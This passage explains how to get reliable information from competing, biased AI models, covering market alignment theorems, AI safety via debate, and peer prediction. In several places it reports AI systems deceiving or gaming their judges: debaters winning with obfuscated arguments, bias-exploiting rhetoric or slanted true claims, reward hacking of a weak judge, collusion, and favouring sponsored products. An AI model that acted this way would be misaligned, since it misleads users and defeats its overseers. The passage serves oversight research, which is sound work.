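Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies had planned together, both would have revealed what they knew. Disclosure fails because each company can reveal facts only about its own drug. If each could also publish results on the other's drug, each would gain by doing so, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

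Gentzkow and Kamenica found the general condition behind this. They call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if each informant, whatever the others reveal, can produce alone any more informative outcome that the whole group could produce. There, planning together can never reveal more than competing. If it did, at least one informant would prefer the more informative outcome and could produce it alone, so the less informative outcome would not be an equilibrium. Whenever the condition fails, competing reveals less than planning together under some preferences.

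They also showed that if the setting is Blackwell-connected and all the informants can reveal exactly the same things, neither adding an informant nor sharpening the conflict between two informants ever makes the least informative equilibrium less informative. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the informants reveal everything they can. These results assume that the informants choose at the same time. When they choose in turn, one may keep quiet to avoid provoking further disclosures.

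Having more informants can help even when each can reveal facts only about itself. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) shows that when rivals each disclose information about the quality of their own proposal, they reveal more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure in the limit. Competition also has some laboratory support. In Wu and Ye's experiment, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders who moved in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did.

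Language models trained on the same public literature may come close to meeting the Blackwell condition, since each could give the doctor any information the others could. The condition fails if one provider has data from unpublished trials that the others lack.

### Market alignment

Collina and colleagues extend this theory from single messages to conversations, and from opposed interests to a wider class. Their game has four steps:

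1. Each provider fixes a policy, which determines the model's next message from what the model knows and the conversation so far.
2. The doctor learns the policies and decides how she will question the models and use their answers.
3. A patient arrives. The doctor makes her own observations, and the models have information that she lacks.
4. She converses with each model separately and prescribes a drug. Her payoff and every provider's payoff depend on the prescription and on the patient's true state.

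Let u(a, y) be the doctor's payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of provider i. The market is aligned to within an error ε if there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs tracks the doctor's payoff, apart from a constant that does not affect anyone's choices.

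In the two-drug example, provider A's payoff is the doctor's score plus 5 if she prescribes drug A, and provider B's is her score plus 5 if she prescribes drug B. With equal weights, the average payoff is her score plus 2.5 whichever drug she prescribes, so c is −2.5 and ε is 0. The biases do not have to be equally strong. If provider B gained only 1 point when she prescribed drug B, weights of one-sixth on A and five-sixths on B would also give an ε of 0.

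### Why the doctor loses at most 2ε

The first theorem assumes that a single, perfectly aligned model could tell the doctor which action is best. In every equilibrium of the game, she then does at most 2ε worse than she would with that model.

To see why, suppose the two models together led her to prescribe drug A for the first three kinds of patient, as model A alone would. The table compares the average payoffs with those she and the providers would get if she always knew d.

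| | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A for patients with d = 8, 3 and −3 | 2 | 5.75 | 3.25 |
| The better drug for every patient | 2.75 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

The proof runs as follows.

1. Either provider could switch to a policy of reporting d honestly. The doctor would then prescribe the better drug for every patient, no matter which provider had switched.
2. In an equilibrium, neither provider gains by switching. Each one's payoff is therefore at least as high as it would be under honest reporting.
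3. The average of their payoffs must then also be at least as high as under honest reporting.
4. That average is always the doctor's payoff plus 2.5, so her payoff must be at least as high too.

The first row of the table cannot be an equilibrium, because provider B would gain two points by switching to an honest model. Provider A would lose half a point, but the average of the two would rise by 0.75, which equals the doctor's loss. Any arrangement that lowers the doctor's payoff also lowers the providers' average payoff, so at least one of them would do better with an honest model.

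When market alignment is only approximate, step 4 can be off by ε in the equilibrium and by another ε under honest reporting, which gives the 2ε. The doctor does not need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof. By contrast, Battaglini's method of asking each informant a different question requires her to know the direction of each bias.

### Imperfect users and users who pick one provider

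Step 1 depends on the doctor learning exactly which drug is better. If an honest model could give her only a rough idea, she might also use the other model's answers, and the result could depend on which provider had switched. A tiny difference in what she learned might change which drug she chose.

Collina and colleagues' second version removes these jumps by having the user commit to simpler behaviour. In each round she honestly states how good she thinks each action is. At the end she chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power λ times its estimated value, a rule that behavioural economists call *quantal response*. For example, if she rates two drugs 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is 20, she prescribes the better one 88% of the time. Her occasional worse choices lower her expected payoff by at most the logarithm of the number of actions divided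 by λ, which is 0.035 here. But small differences in what she learns now produce only small differences in what she does, and the theorem still holds with some extra error terms.

This version also assumes, roughly, that the doctor's observations and the model's information are each less useful once she has the other. Even then, the guarantee is weak in practice because it improves very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two drugs and a 5% allowance for conversations that fail to converge, it takes about 120 million rounds before the formula limits the error in her estimates to less than the whole payoff scale. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

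A third version drops these conditions and changes the game so that the user evaluates all the models, picks the one that serves her best on average, and consults only that one, as a hospital might after a trial period. She again does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. The providers still care what she prescribes even if she picks a rival's model.

The competition then resembles a price war. Model A starts by recommending drug A for patients with d = −3, which leaves the doctor with 2 points. Provider B can attract her with a policy that errs towards drug B slightly less often than model A errs towards drug A. Provider A then has reason to offer a slightly more honest policy, and this continues until no profitable error is left.

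*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. The receiver again picks one sender, and she gets the full benefit of the information in every equilibrium if the senders are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences.

### Models designed as if they had no rivals

Market alignment alone does not protect the doctor, even when the two models' biases cancel perfectly. Suppose each provider designs its model as if the doctor would consult no other. Model A recommends drug A unless d is −8, and model B recommends drug B unless d is 8. When the models agree, she knows which drug is better. When they disagree, she knows only that d is 3 or −3, and she can do no better than guess. She averages 2 points, the same as she would with either model alone.

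Collina and colleagues prove the general point (their Theorem 7) with a prosecutor and a defence attorney. The chance of guilt is two-thirds, and the judge's payoff equals the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs. The prosecutor reveals nothing because he thinks he is the only informant and the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney designs a signal that gets every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge hears both and is right two-thirds of the time, the same accuracy she would get by convicting everyone.

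Strategic rivalry closes the gap. If the doctor prescribes drug A whenever the models disagree, provider B gains by telling her which of these patients have d = −3, and if she prescribes drug B instead, provider A gains by telling her which have d = 3. A provider will do this only if it takes the other model's answers into account. A user therefore cannot rely on the theorem when she consults systems that were each built in isolation, however many she consults.

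### What the experiments measured

Most of Collina and colleagues' experiments test whether a weighted mix of models can match a user's preferences better than any single model. In one, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and these scores stood in for the user's preferences. Another model then rephrased the instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect imitations of this user. In a second experiment, the target was people's average film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and the models came from 100 versions of a prompt about an average viewer. In both, the researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

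| | Cut in squared error, compared with the best single model |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, weights adding up to 1 | about 52% |
| ETHICS, any non-negative weights | about 52% |
| MovieLens, weights adding up to 1 | about 71% |
| MovieLens, any non-negative weights | about 75% |

Simple averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single model. This counts against one reason for expecting market alignment, which is that training resembles a random draw centred on the user's preferences. If it did, the average of 100 draws should have come close to those preferences. The prompted models seem to have shared some errors, which is unsurprising because one underlying model produced all the scores. The best mixes also relied on a minority of the models, about 18 for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens when the weights did not have to add up to 1.

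The researchers found the same pattern in opinion polls. They compared the answers of nine language models with those of individual Americans, sampling 50 people from each of four surveys. The best weighted mix of the models consistently matched people's answers more closely than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as they added models.

These tests with language models check the market alignment condition but not strategic behaviour, because no model or provider in them chose a policy in response to a rival. They also report average squared error, whereas the theorem's ε is the largest error for any action in any state. A mix that fits well on average could still be far off in the cases where a sponsor has most at stake.

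Collina and colleagues simulated the strategic part with small tables of payoffs instead of language models. Up to six simulated providers took turns, each changing its policy whenever a change would win the user and raise its own payoff. They also searched for the equilibrium worst for the user. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical limit, though it sometimes matched it, and in most cases adding a second provider improved it substantially. They report that competition did not always help when market alignment failed.

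### Where the guarantee can fail

The most obvious danger is a bias that no provider balances. Suppose drug B is a cheap generic with no sponsor, and both providers have a five-point interest in drug A. The best choice of constant leaves an ε of 2.5, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 5 points, more than the 2.75 that perfect information is worth to the doctor. In one equilibrium, both models recommend drug A for the first three kinds of patient, and the doctor averages 2. Adding ten more models with the same bias would not change this. Adding one model from an insurer with even a one-point interest in the generic would restore exact market alignment, and the doctor would lose nothing in any equilibrium.

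The theorem also assumes that all the models have the same information. If only model A can identify the patients with d = −3, provider B cannot make the switch to honesty that the proof depends on. The providers must also share the doctor's beliefs about how common each kind of patient is. If provider B wrongly thought that no patients had d = −3, it would see no gain in correcting model A's advice about them.

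Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that the user knows the deployed policies and responds to them perfectly. The doctor scores 0.75 points more per patient with an honest model than with model A's biased policy. If patients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 11,000 patients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A provider has little reason to offer an honest model if the doctor cannot tell that it is better. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the problems their users and providers solve may be computationally infeasible. They add that agents that change over time may not be committed to any policy, in which case cheap talk would describe the situation better.

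Competition could even make matters worse if users reward confidence or flattery, because this would push providers towards those qualities instead of towards serving users well. *Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) finds that optimising language models to win over audiences can systematically erode their alignment. This is compatible with the theorem, which assumes that the user always picks the policy that serves her best.

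### Users who want different things

One model usually serves many people. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection game to several users with different preferences, and compares providers that can set a separate policy for each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one. It also covers models with different information. In that case the benchmark is an aligned model that has only the information shared by all the relevant providers, so the guarantee does not cover one provider's unpublished trials.

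The main condition, weak market alignment, applies the earlier idea user by user. Each provider's payoff must be a sum of parts, one for each user, and each user's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. With personalised policies, every user then does nearly as well as the benchmark in every equilibrium. If one user were badly served, some provider would gain by offering her a better policy without changing what other users hear.

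With a single policy for everyone, the same condition can leave all users uninformed. Suppose provider 1 gains one point if hospital 1 chooses the right drug, and two points if hospital 2 prescribes neither drug. Provider 2 has the same interests with the hospitals reversed. If either provider tells both hospitals which drug is better, it gains one point and loses two, so both providers stay silent. With personalised policies, provider 1 would inform hospital 1 and provider 2 would inform hospital 2.

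Collina and colleagues show that a common policy can still work under a stronger condition, in which each provider's own payoff is close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs and the provider can reveal everything it knows. But this guarantee can be lost when a new user arrives. In one of their examples, a provider fully informs its only user until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep from acting. It then tells neither user anything, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to two-thirds. With personalised policies, a newcomer cannot harm existing users in this way. The stronger condition also fitted the polling data less well, with errors about 40% larger.

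Personalisation helps in this theory only because each user can turn to a rival. A provider without rivals could use personalisation to exploit each user separately, much as the models in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test favoured sponsored flights more often when users seemed well off. Personalised policies are also harder to check, because how a model treated other hospitals may be a poor guide to how it will treat this one.

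## Debate before a judge

In Collina and colleagues' theory, providers compete by choosing policies, and their models never respond to each other. The doctor could instead have two models argue in front of her and reward whichever one convinces her. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way when people cannot check the systems' work without help. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner.

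The rewards are zero-sum, so one model gains exactly what the other loses. If training works as intended, it gives each model the goal of winning, not of getting a particular drug prescribed. Each model can choose its answer, so it could win by naming a cheap generic that neither sponsor wants the doctor to consider.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They accept that only experiments can show where it holds. If it holds, they hope that in equilibrium both models will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a liar would expect its opponent to expose the lie and win.

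### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Suppose a doctor wants to know how many of 1,024 patients recovered on drug A. The hospital has every patient's record, but the doctor has no time to read them all. The true number is 600, but model A's answer is 640.

1. Model A has to say how many recovered among the first 512 patients and how many among the last 512. Its two numbers must add up to 640, so at least one of them is false. It says 340 and 300.
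2. Model B replies that the 340 is false.
3. Model A splits those 512 patients into two groups of 256 and gives a number for each. Model B again names a group whose number is false.
4. After ten splits, one patient is left. Model A says that this patient recovered, and the doctor opens the record and sees that he did not.

The doctor has added ten pairs of numbers and read one record. If model A had told the truth throughout, every challenge would have ended at a record that supported A's claim. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Such a debate is short because it follows a single line of argument, and the models have a strong incentive to choose the line that settles the dispute.

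Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a judge with modest computing time and perfect debaters can settle any problem that a computer could solve with modest memory, even if solving it directly would take far too long. Debate lets a judge settle more questions with evidence she can check, but she must still be able to trust what she sees at the end. If model A could forge the last record, the ten splits would be worthless.

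Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, one debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to one step it says is wrong. The judge reads only that step's location, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text. A calculation a thousand times as long adds only ten more bits. They proved that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. These figures leave out the work of the debaters, one of whom has to write out the million steps while the other has to find the mistake.

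### Flaws that nobody can find

In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters may know that there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can locate it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes experiments from 2020 in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters on the wrong side could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents had no simple way to rebut.

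For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. To show which of these ten claims is false, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for large enough numbers. The honest debater therefore loses despite knowing that the number is not prime.

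*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent that can do vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge step by step. The protocols therefore lose the main advantage of the halving method, in which debaters only need to spell out the part in dispute.

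*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the halving idea but changes who has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right about the direction, and loses in proportion if it is wrong. The process repeats until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

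In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either. If it picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing, even though the estimator hasn't found a factor.

This protection also defeats some honest arguments, so the protocol needs two assumptions to be useful. The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it relies on, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. That majority disappears only if at least 100 of the 400 are flawed. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%. By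 contrast, suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is always wrong. Each step is 99% likely to be right, but the argument is certain to fail. The protocol may reject a true conclusion if the prover can find only fragile arguments like this for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer that error to accepting a false conclusion.

The original theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. Even with this correction, the estimator's work can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. The reward the theorem guarantees an honest prover also shrinks with every level of the argument. If doubts can grow fourfold at each level and there are five levels below the original question, the guarantee is only 1/4,096 of the largest reward in the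 final round. A reward that small may be hard to learn from in training.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would need before citing debate as evidence that a system is safe. People's judgements must reward correct answers reliably enough, and the models must not hold back winning arguments during training, as colluding debaters might. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case based on debate.

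### Even and odd numbers of debaters

The outcome of a debate with more than two debaters can depend on whether their number is even or odd. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies agents that all know which of two answers is true. They answer in turn, and each hears the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. If they disagree, each presents evidence over many rounds, and the human chooses the answer with more support. The agents who gave the chosen answer share one unit of credit equally, on average.

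Two small factors decide the outcome. Evidence for the truth is slightly more convincing than evidence for the lie, but not by enough to outweigh an extra agent arguing for the lie. Each agent also slightly prefers the human to be wrong, although it cares much more about credit.

When two agents give different answers, they tie, and the tie is resolved in favor of the true answer. If agent 1 lies, agent 2 can therefore tell the truth and take all the credit. Agent 1 foresees this and tells the truth. Agent 2 then tells the truth too, because it would get nothing for lying.

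With three agents there are no ties, and the majority wins. Suppose agent 1 tells the truth and agent 2 lies. Agent 3 gets half the credit whichever side it joins, so it acts on its slight preference for the human to be mistaken, and lies. Agent 2 therefore gets half the credit if it contradicts an honest agent 1, but only a third if it agrees. Since honesty would leave agent 1 with nothing, agent 1 lies and the others join it. Sornwanee proves that the same pattern holds for larger groups, and that it reverses when both small preferences reverse.

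| | Even number of agents | Odd number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Truth slightly easier to support, agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong | All tell the truth | All lie |
| Truth slightly harder to support, agents slightly prefer the human to be right | All lie | All tell the truth |

The lower left cell may be the most surprising, because every agent there would prefer that the human get the right answer. The outcome depends on which side wins a tie when the number of agents is even, and on what the agents want when the number is odd and their options would earn them the same credit.

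Much of this depends on the agents answering in turn. If three agents answered at the same time, unanimous truth would also be an equilibrium, because a lone liar would lose the vote and get no credit. The model also allows only two answers, gives every agent perfect foresight and assumes that the human doesn't consider why an agent chose to present its evidence. It also requires her to accept a unanimous answer. Without that rule, a doctor who knew that she faced three such liars could do the opposite of what they said, which would change their incentives. The theorem shows that adding one debater can turn a group of truth-tellers into liars, but it is not a reason for her to choose an even number of models.

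### People as judges

Sornwanee assumes a human who weighs evidence by a fixed formula, and Irving and colleagues assume a judge who rules correctly once the dispute is narrow enough. Experiments test how well real judges do, usually by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Early experiments had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that debate helped in Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, where the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser,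 may reflect the harm that adviser can do. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in a 2023 experiment arose because a human consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

More recent studies test whether debate can correct what people already believe. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who were sceptical. These judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o, either as two debaters or as one consultant. They could question the models, which had reference sources. Carro and colleagues used ten less familiar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters and the consultant, and gave each participant only one debate. The table shows how often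 judges were right before and after hearing from the models.

| | Debate | One consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the consultant did the most damage when it argued against a judge who was right. These judges kept their correct answer only 49% of the time. Debate protected mainstream judges especially well. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of consultancy sessions. For sceptical judges, the small difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could have been due to chance.

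Debate's measured advantage over a single consultant depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If judges had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would have done about as well as they did with debate. A doctor with one good model and no particular reason to suspect it may therefore gain little from staging a debate. She gains more when she cannot tell whether the model is arguing for the right answer.

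Carro and colleagues' participants improved more, but they had more room to improve because they began below 50% on questions with two possible answers. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a point related to the one debated. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain a change of that size. Their best result came from groups, where a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier than voting because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one, although the pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

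A debater can also win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates around four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. Liu and colleagues then had a model rewrite one side's speeches using one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on early information, fallacious reasoning, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

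On average, the rewriting moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to establish that any of them works by itself. The techniques helped whichever side used them, whether it was arguing for the truth or the lie, so training would reward style as well as truth. A shift of this size would be enough to cancel the 7.6 points by which Carro and colleagues' judges beat a coin toss.

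Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. This probably makes the effect larger than it would be for typical jargon or padding. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge, so their method may fairly imitate what a debater would learn.

### Language models as judges

People are too slow to judge the millions of debates that training might require, so developers would probably use weaker models to judge many of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not generally help such judges. When the instructions included no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

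*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees, so neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The paper compares this with letting the first model argue unopposed. Across five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, the critic clearly helped in three and made no difference in two.

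In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a hospital could run the same test on past cases before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable.

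These studies use models as they are, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge that its solution was right, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticize the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

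Debate raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But accuracy held up as training went on, which matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. A rebuttal also helped when the judge was even weaker, in contrast to Elasky and colleagues' finding for models that had no debate training.

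However, the critic had to keep its objections short. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut off some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. They contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

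### Opponents or colleagues

If debaters waste effort on fooling the judge, perhaps they should not be opponents. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, using the task of finding mistakes in another model's answers. Different models miss different mistakes, so a perfect combination of two models would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better one alone.

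On a score that mainly rewards catching mistakes, competitive debate came out 14 to 45 points below the better single model in four of the six pairs. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Asking the two models to reach a consensus also failed, because stronger models gave up correct objections in order to agree. The result was close to the average of the two models.

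Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of competitive debate to cheap talk, which always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement. More informative equilibria may exist, and the successful experiments may have reached them. A judge who doesn't ignore uninformative messages can do worse than with no debate.

In their alternative, each model is asked to supply any evidence the other has missed, admit when the other is right and look for weaknesses in its own claims, while software checks every quotation word for word. Of the methods they compared, only this one beat the better single model on average. Their proof that it should do at least as well as competition assumes that the models' goal is to inform the judge. The doctor cannot assume this of two sponsored models, and instructing them to cooperate would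 not remove their sponsors' interests. The check on quotations would still help her.

Cooperation can also help debaters learn. Most theories of debate assume that the debaters know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters have to work out the judge's standards from her verdicts, and nobody tells them the true answers. The paper proves that in some cases opponents can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Opponents choose arguments to win the current round, whereas cooperating debaters can choose the arguments they will learn the most from when the judge rules. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are, and it again requires debaters who share the aim of getting the answers right.

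Lechner and colleagues also found that learning through debate can be very sensitive to a judge's mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a small share of wrong labels eventually causes a similarly small share of errors. In debate, for some problems, each misjudged round can lead to many further errors, whatever learning method is used. Even occasional mistakes by the judge could do lasting damage on such problems, and Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a skilled debater can cause them.

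### True claims with a slant

Debaters can pursue other aims even when the judge always reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many ways to win a debate honestly. A debater can pick true claims that also serve another aim, and choose how to frame and order them. Suppose drug A is better for the doctor's patient. Model A could win by describing how well drug A works, or by dwelling on an old safety scandal at the company that makes drug B. If it always does the latter, the doctor prescribes the right drug each time but gradually comes to distrust everything the rival company makes. An opponent rewarded only for winning has no reason to correct an impression that does not affect the verdict.

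Holland and colleagues studied a form of debate in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. The judge has to tolerate small errors because her own checks are imprecise. The first debater can therefore shift every probability slightly without losing. Each shift conveys very little information about matters outside the debate, but the total the debater can convey grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

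The proposed remedy is to look for errors that persist in one direction over many recent rounds. Suppose a single check is typically off by 10 points, so it cannot reveal a tilt of 3 points. Over 100 rounds, independent errors mostly cancel and the average is typically off by only 1 point, which makes a steady tilt of 3 points detectable. This method gives the judge more work, and it reduces the debater's freedom without removing it. It also needs a series of figures to compare. If model A never gives a false figure but always brings up the scandal, the judge has no errors to average.

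## Scoring informants against one another

A debate is only as reliable as its judge. Peer prediction needs no judge, because it scores each informant on how well its report helps to predict another informant's report. The doctor could therefore use it where no track record is possible, such as for side effects that take twenty years to appear.

### Why matching is the wrong thing to reward

The simplest scheme rewards two models whenever their reports match. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why this fails, and the version published in 2005 became the standard reference for peer prediction. Its example concerns product reviews but also fits the doctor's models.

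Suppose a new drug is equally likely to be good or poor, and each model has read the records of different patients. The records look favourable 85% of the time if the drug is good and 45% of the time if it is poor, which makes 65% overall. A model whose records look unfavourable should still put the chance that the other model's look favourable at 54%. If it earns a point for matching the other model's report, it will report "favourable" despite its own records.

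Miller and colleagues turn each report into a forecast of the other model's report. A hospital that knows these percentages can work out that a model should expect the other to report "favourable" with probability 71% if its own records are favourable, and 54% if they are unfavourable. The hospital then scores the forecast that each report implies with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects the highest score when the forecast matches what it believes. One such rule is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other model actually reported.

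A model with unfavourable records believes the 54% figure, so its expected scores are:

- If it reports "unfavourable": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69.
- If it reports "favourable": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

As long as the other model is honest, a model scores higher by being honest too, and this also holds for a model with favourable records. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. The models don't have to calculate anything, but they have to trust the hospital's calculation.

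### The Bayesian truth serum

The hospital could score these reports only because it knew how often records look favourable. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) avoids this requirement by asking each informant a second question, which is how many of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln (share of informants who gave the answer ÷ average share that informants predicted for it),

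where the average is geometric. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions to explain why this favours honesty. The method works because people treat their own case as evidence about everybody else. Suppose those who have exaggerated expect 60% of people to answer yes, those who have not expect 40%, and both groups know about this difference. Someone who has exaggerated then expects the average prediction to be only 51%, because the other group will guess too low. For this person, "yes" has an expected score of ln (0.60 ÷ 0.51), or about 0.16, and "no" has −0.16. The two scores are reversed for someone who has not exaggerated.

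Prelec's proof assumes a very large number of respondents who start with the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Real people do not meet these assumptions, but the scores still affected their behaviour. Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and asked which they recognised. Some participants knew that the third with the highest truth-serum scores would earn $25, while in the control group a random third earned it. Those competing on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. This was true even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

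The researchers had told these participants that honesty would pay, which alone might have changed their answers. But in another experiment, people who were paid according to their scores without any explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Economists have since proposed many variations on the truth serum. Lehmann (2024) reviews them and suggests that the simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

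### Outweighing a stake in the decision

So far the informants have cared only about their scores, but a sponsored model also cares what the doctor prescribes. We can apply an example from Bergemann and colleagues, which has two types of informant, to a drug that may be dangerous. The drug has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, both models have clean data, so both are high types. If it is dangerous, exactly one model, equally likely to be either, has found a warning sign, so it is a low type. The doctor should prescribe the drug only if both models have clean data, but both models want her to prescribe it regardless.

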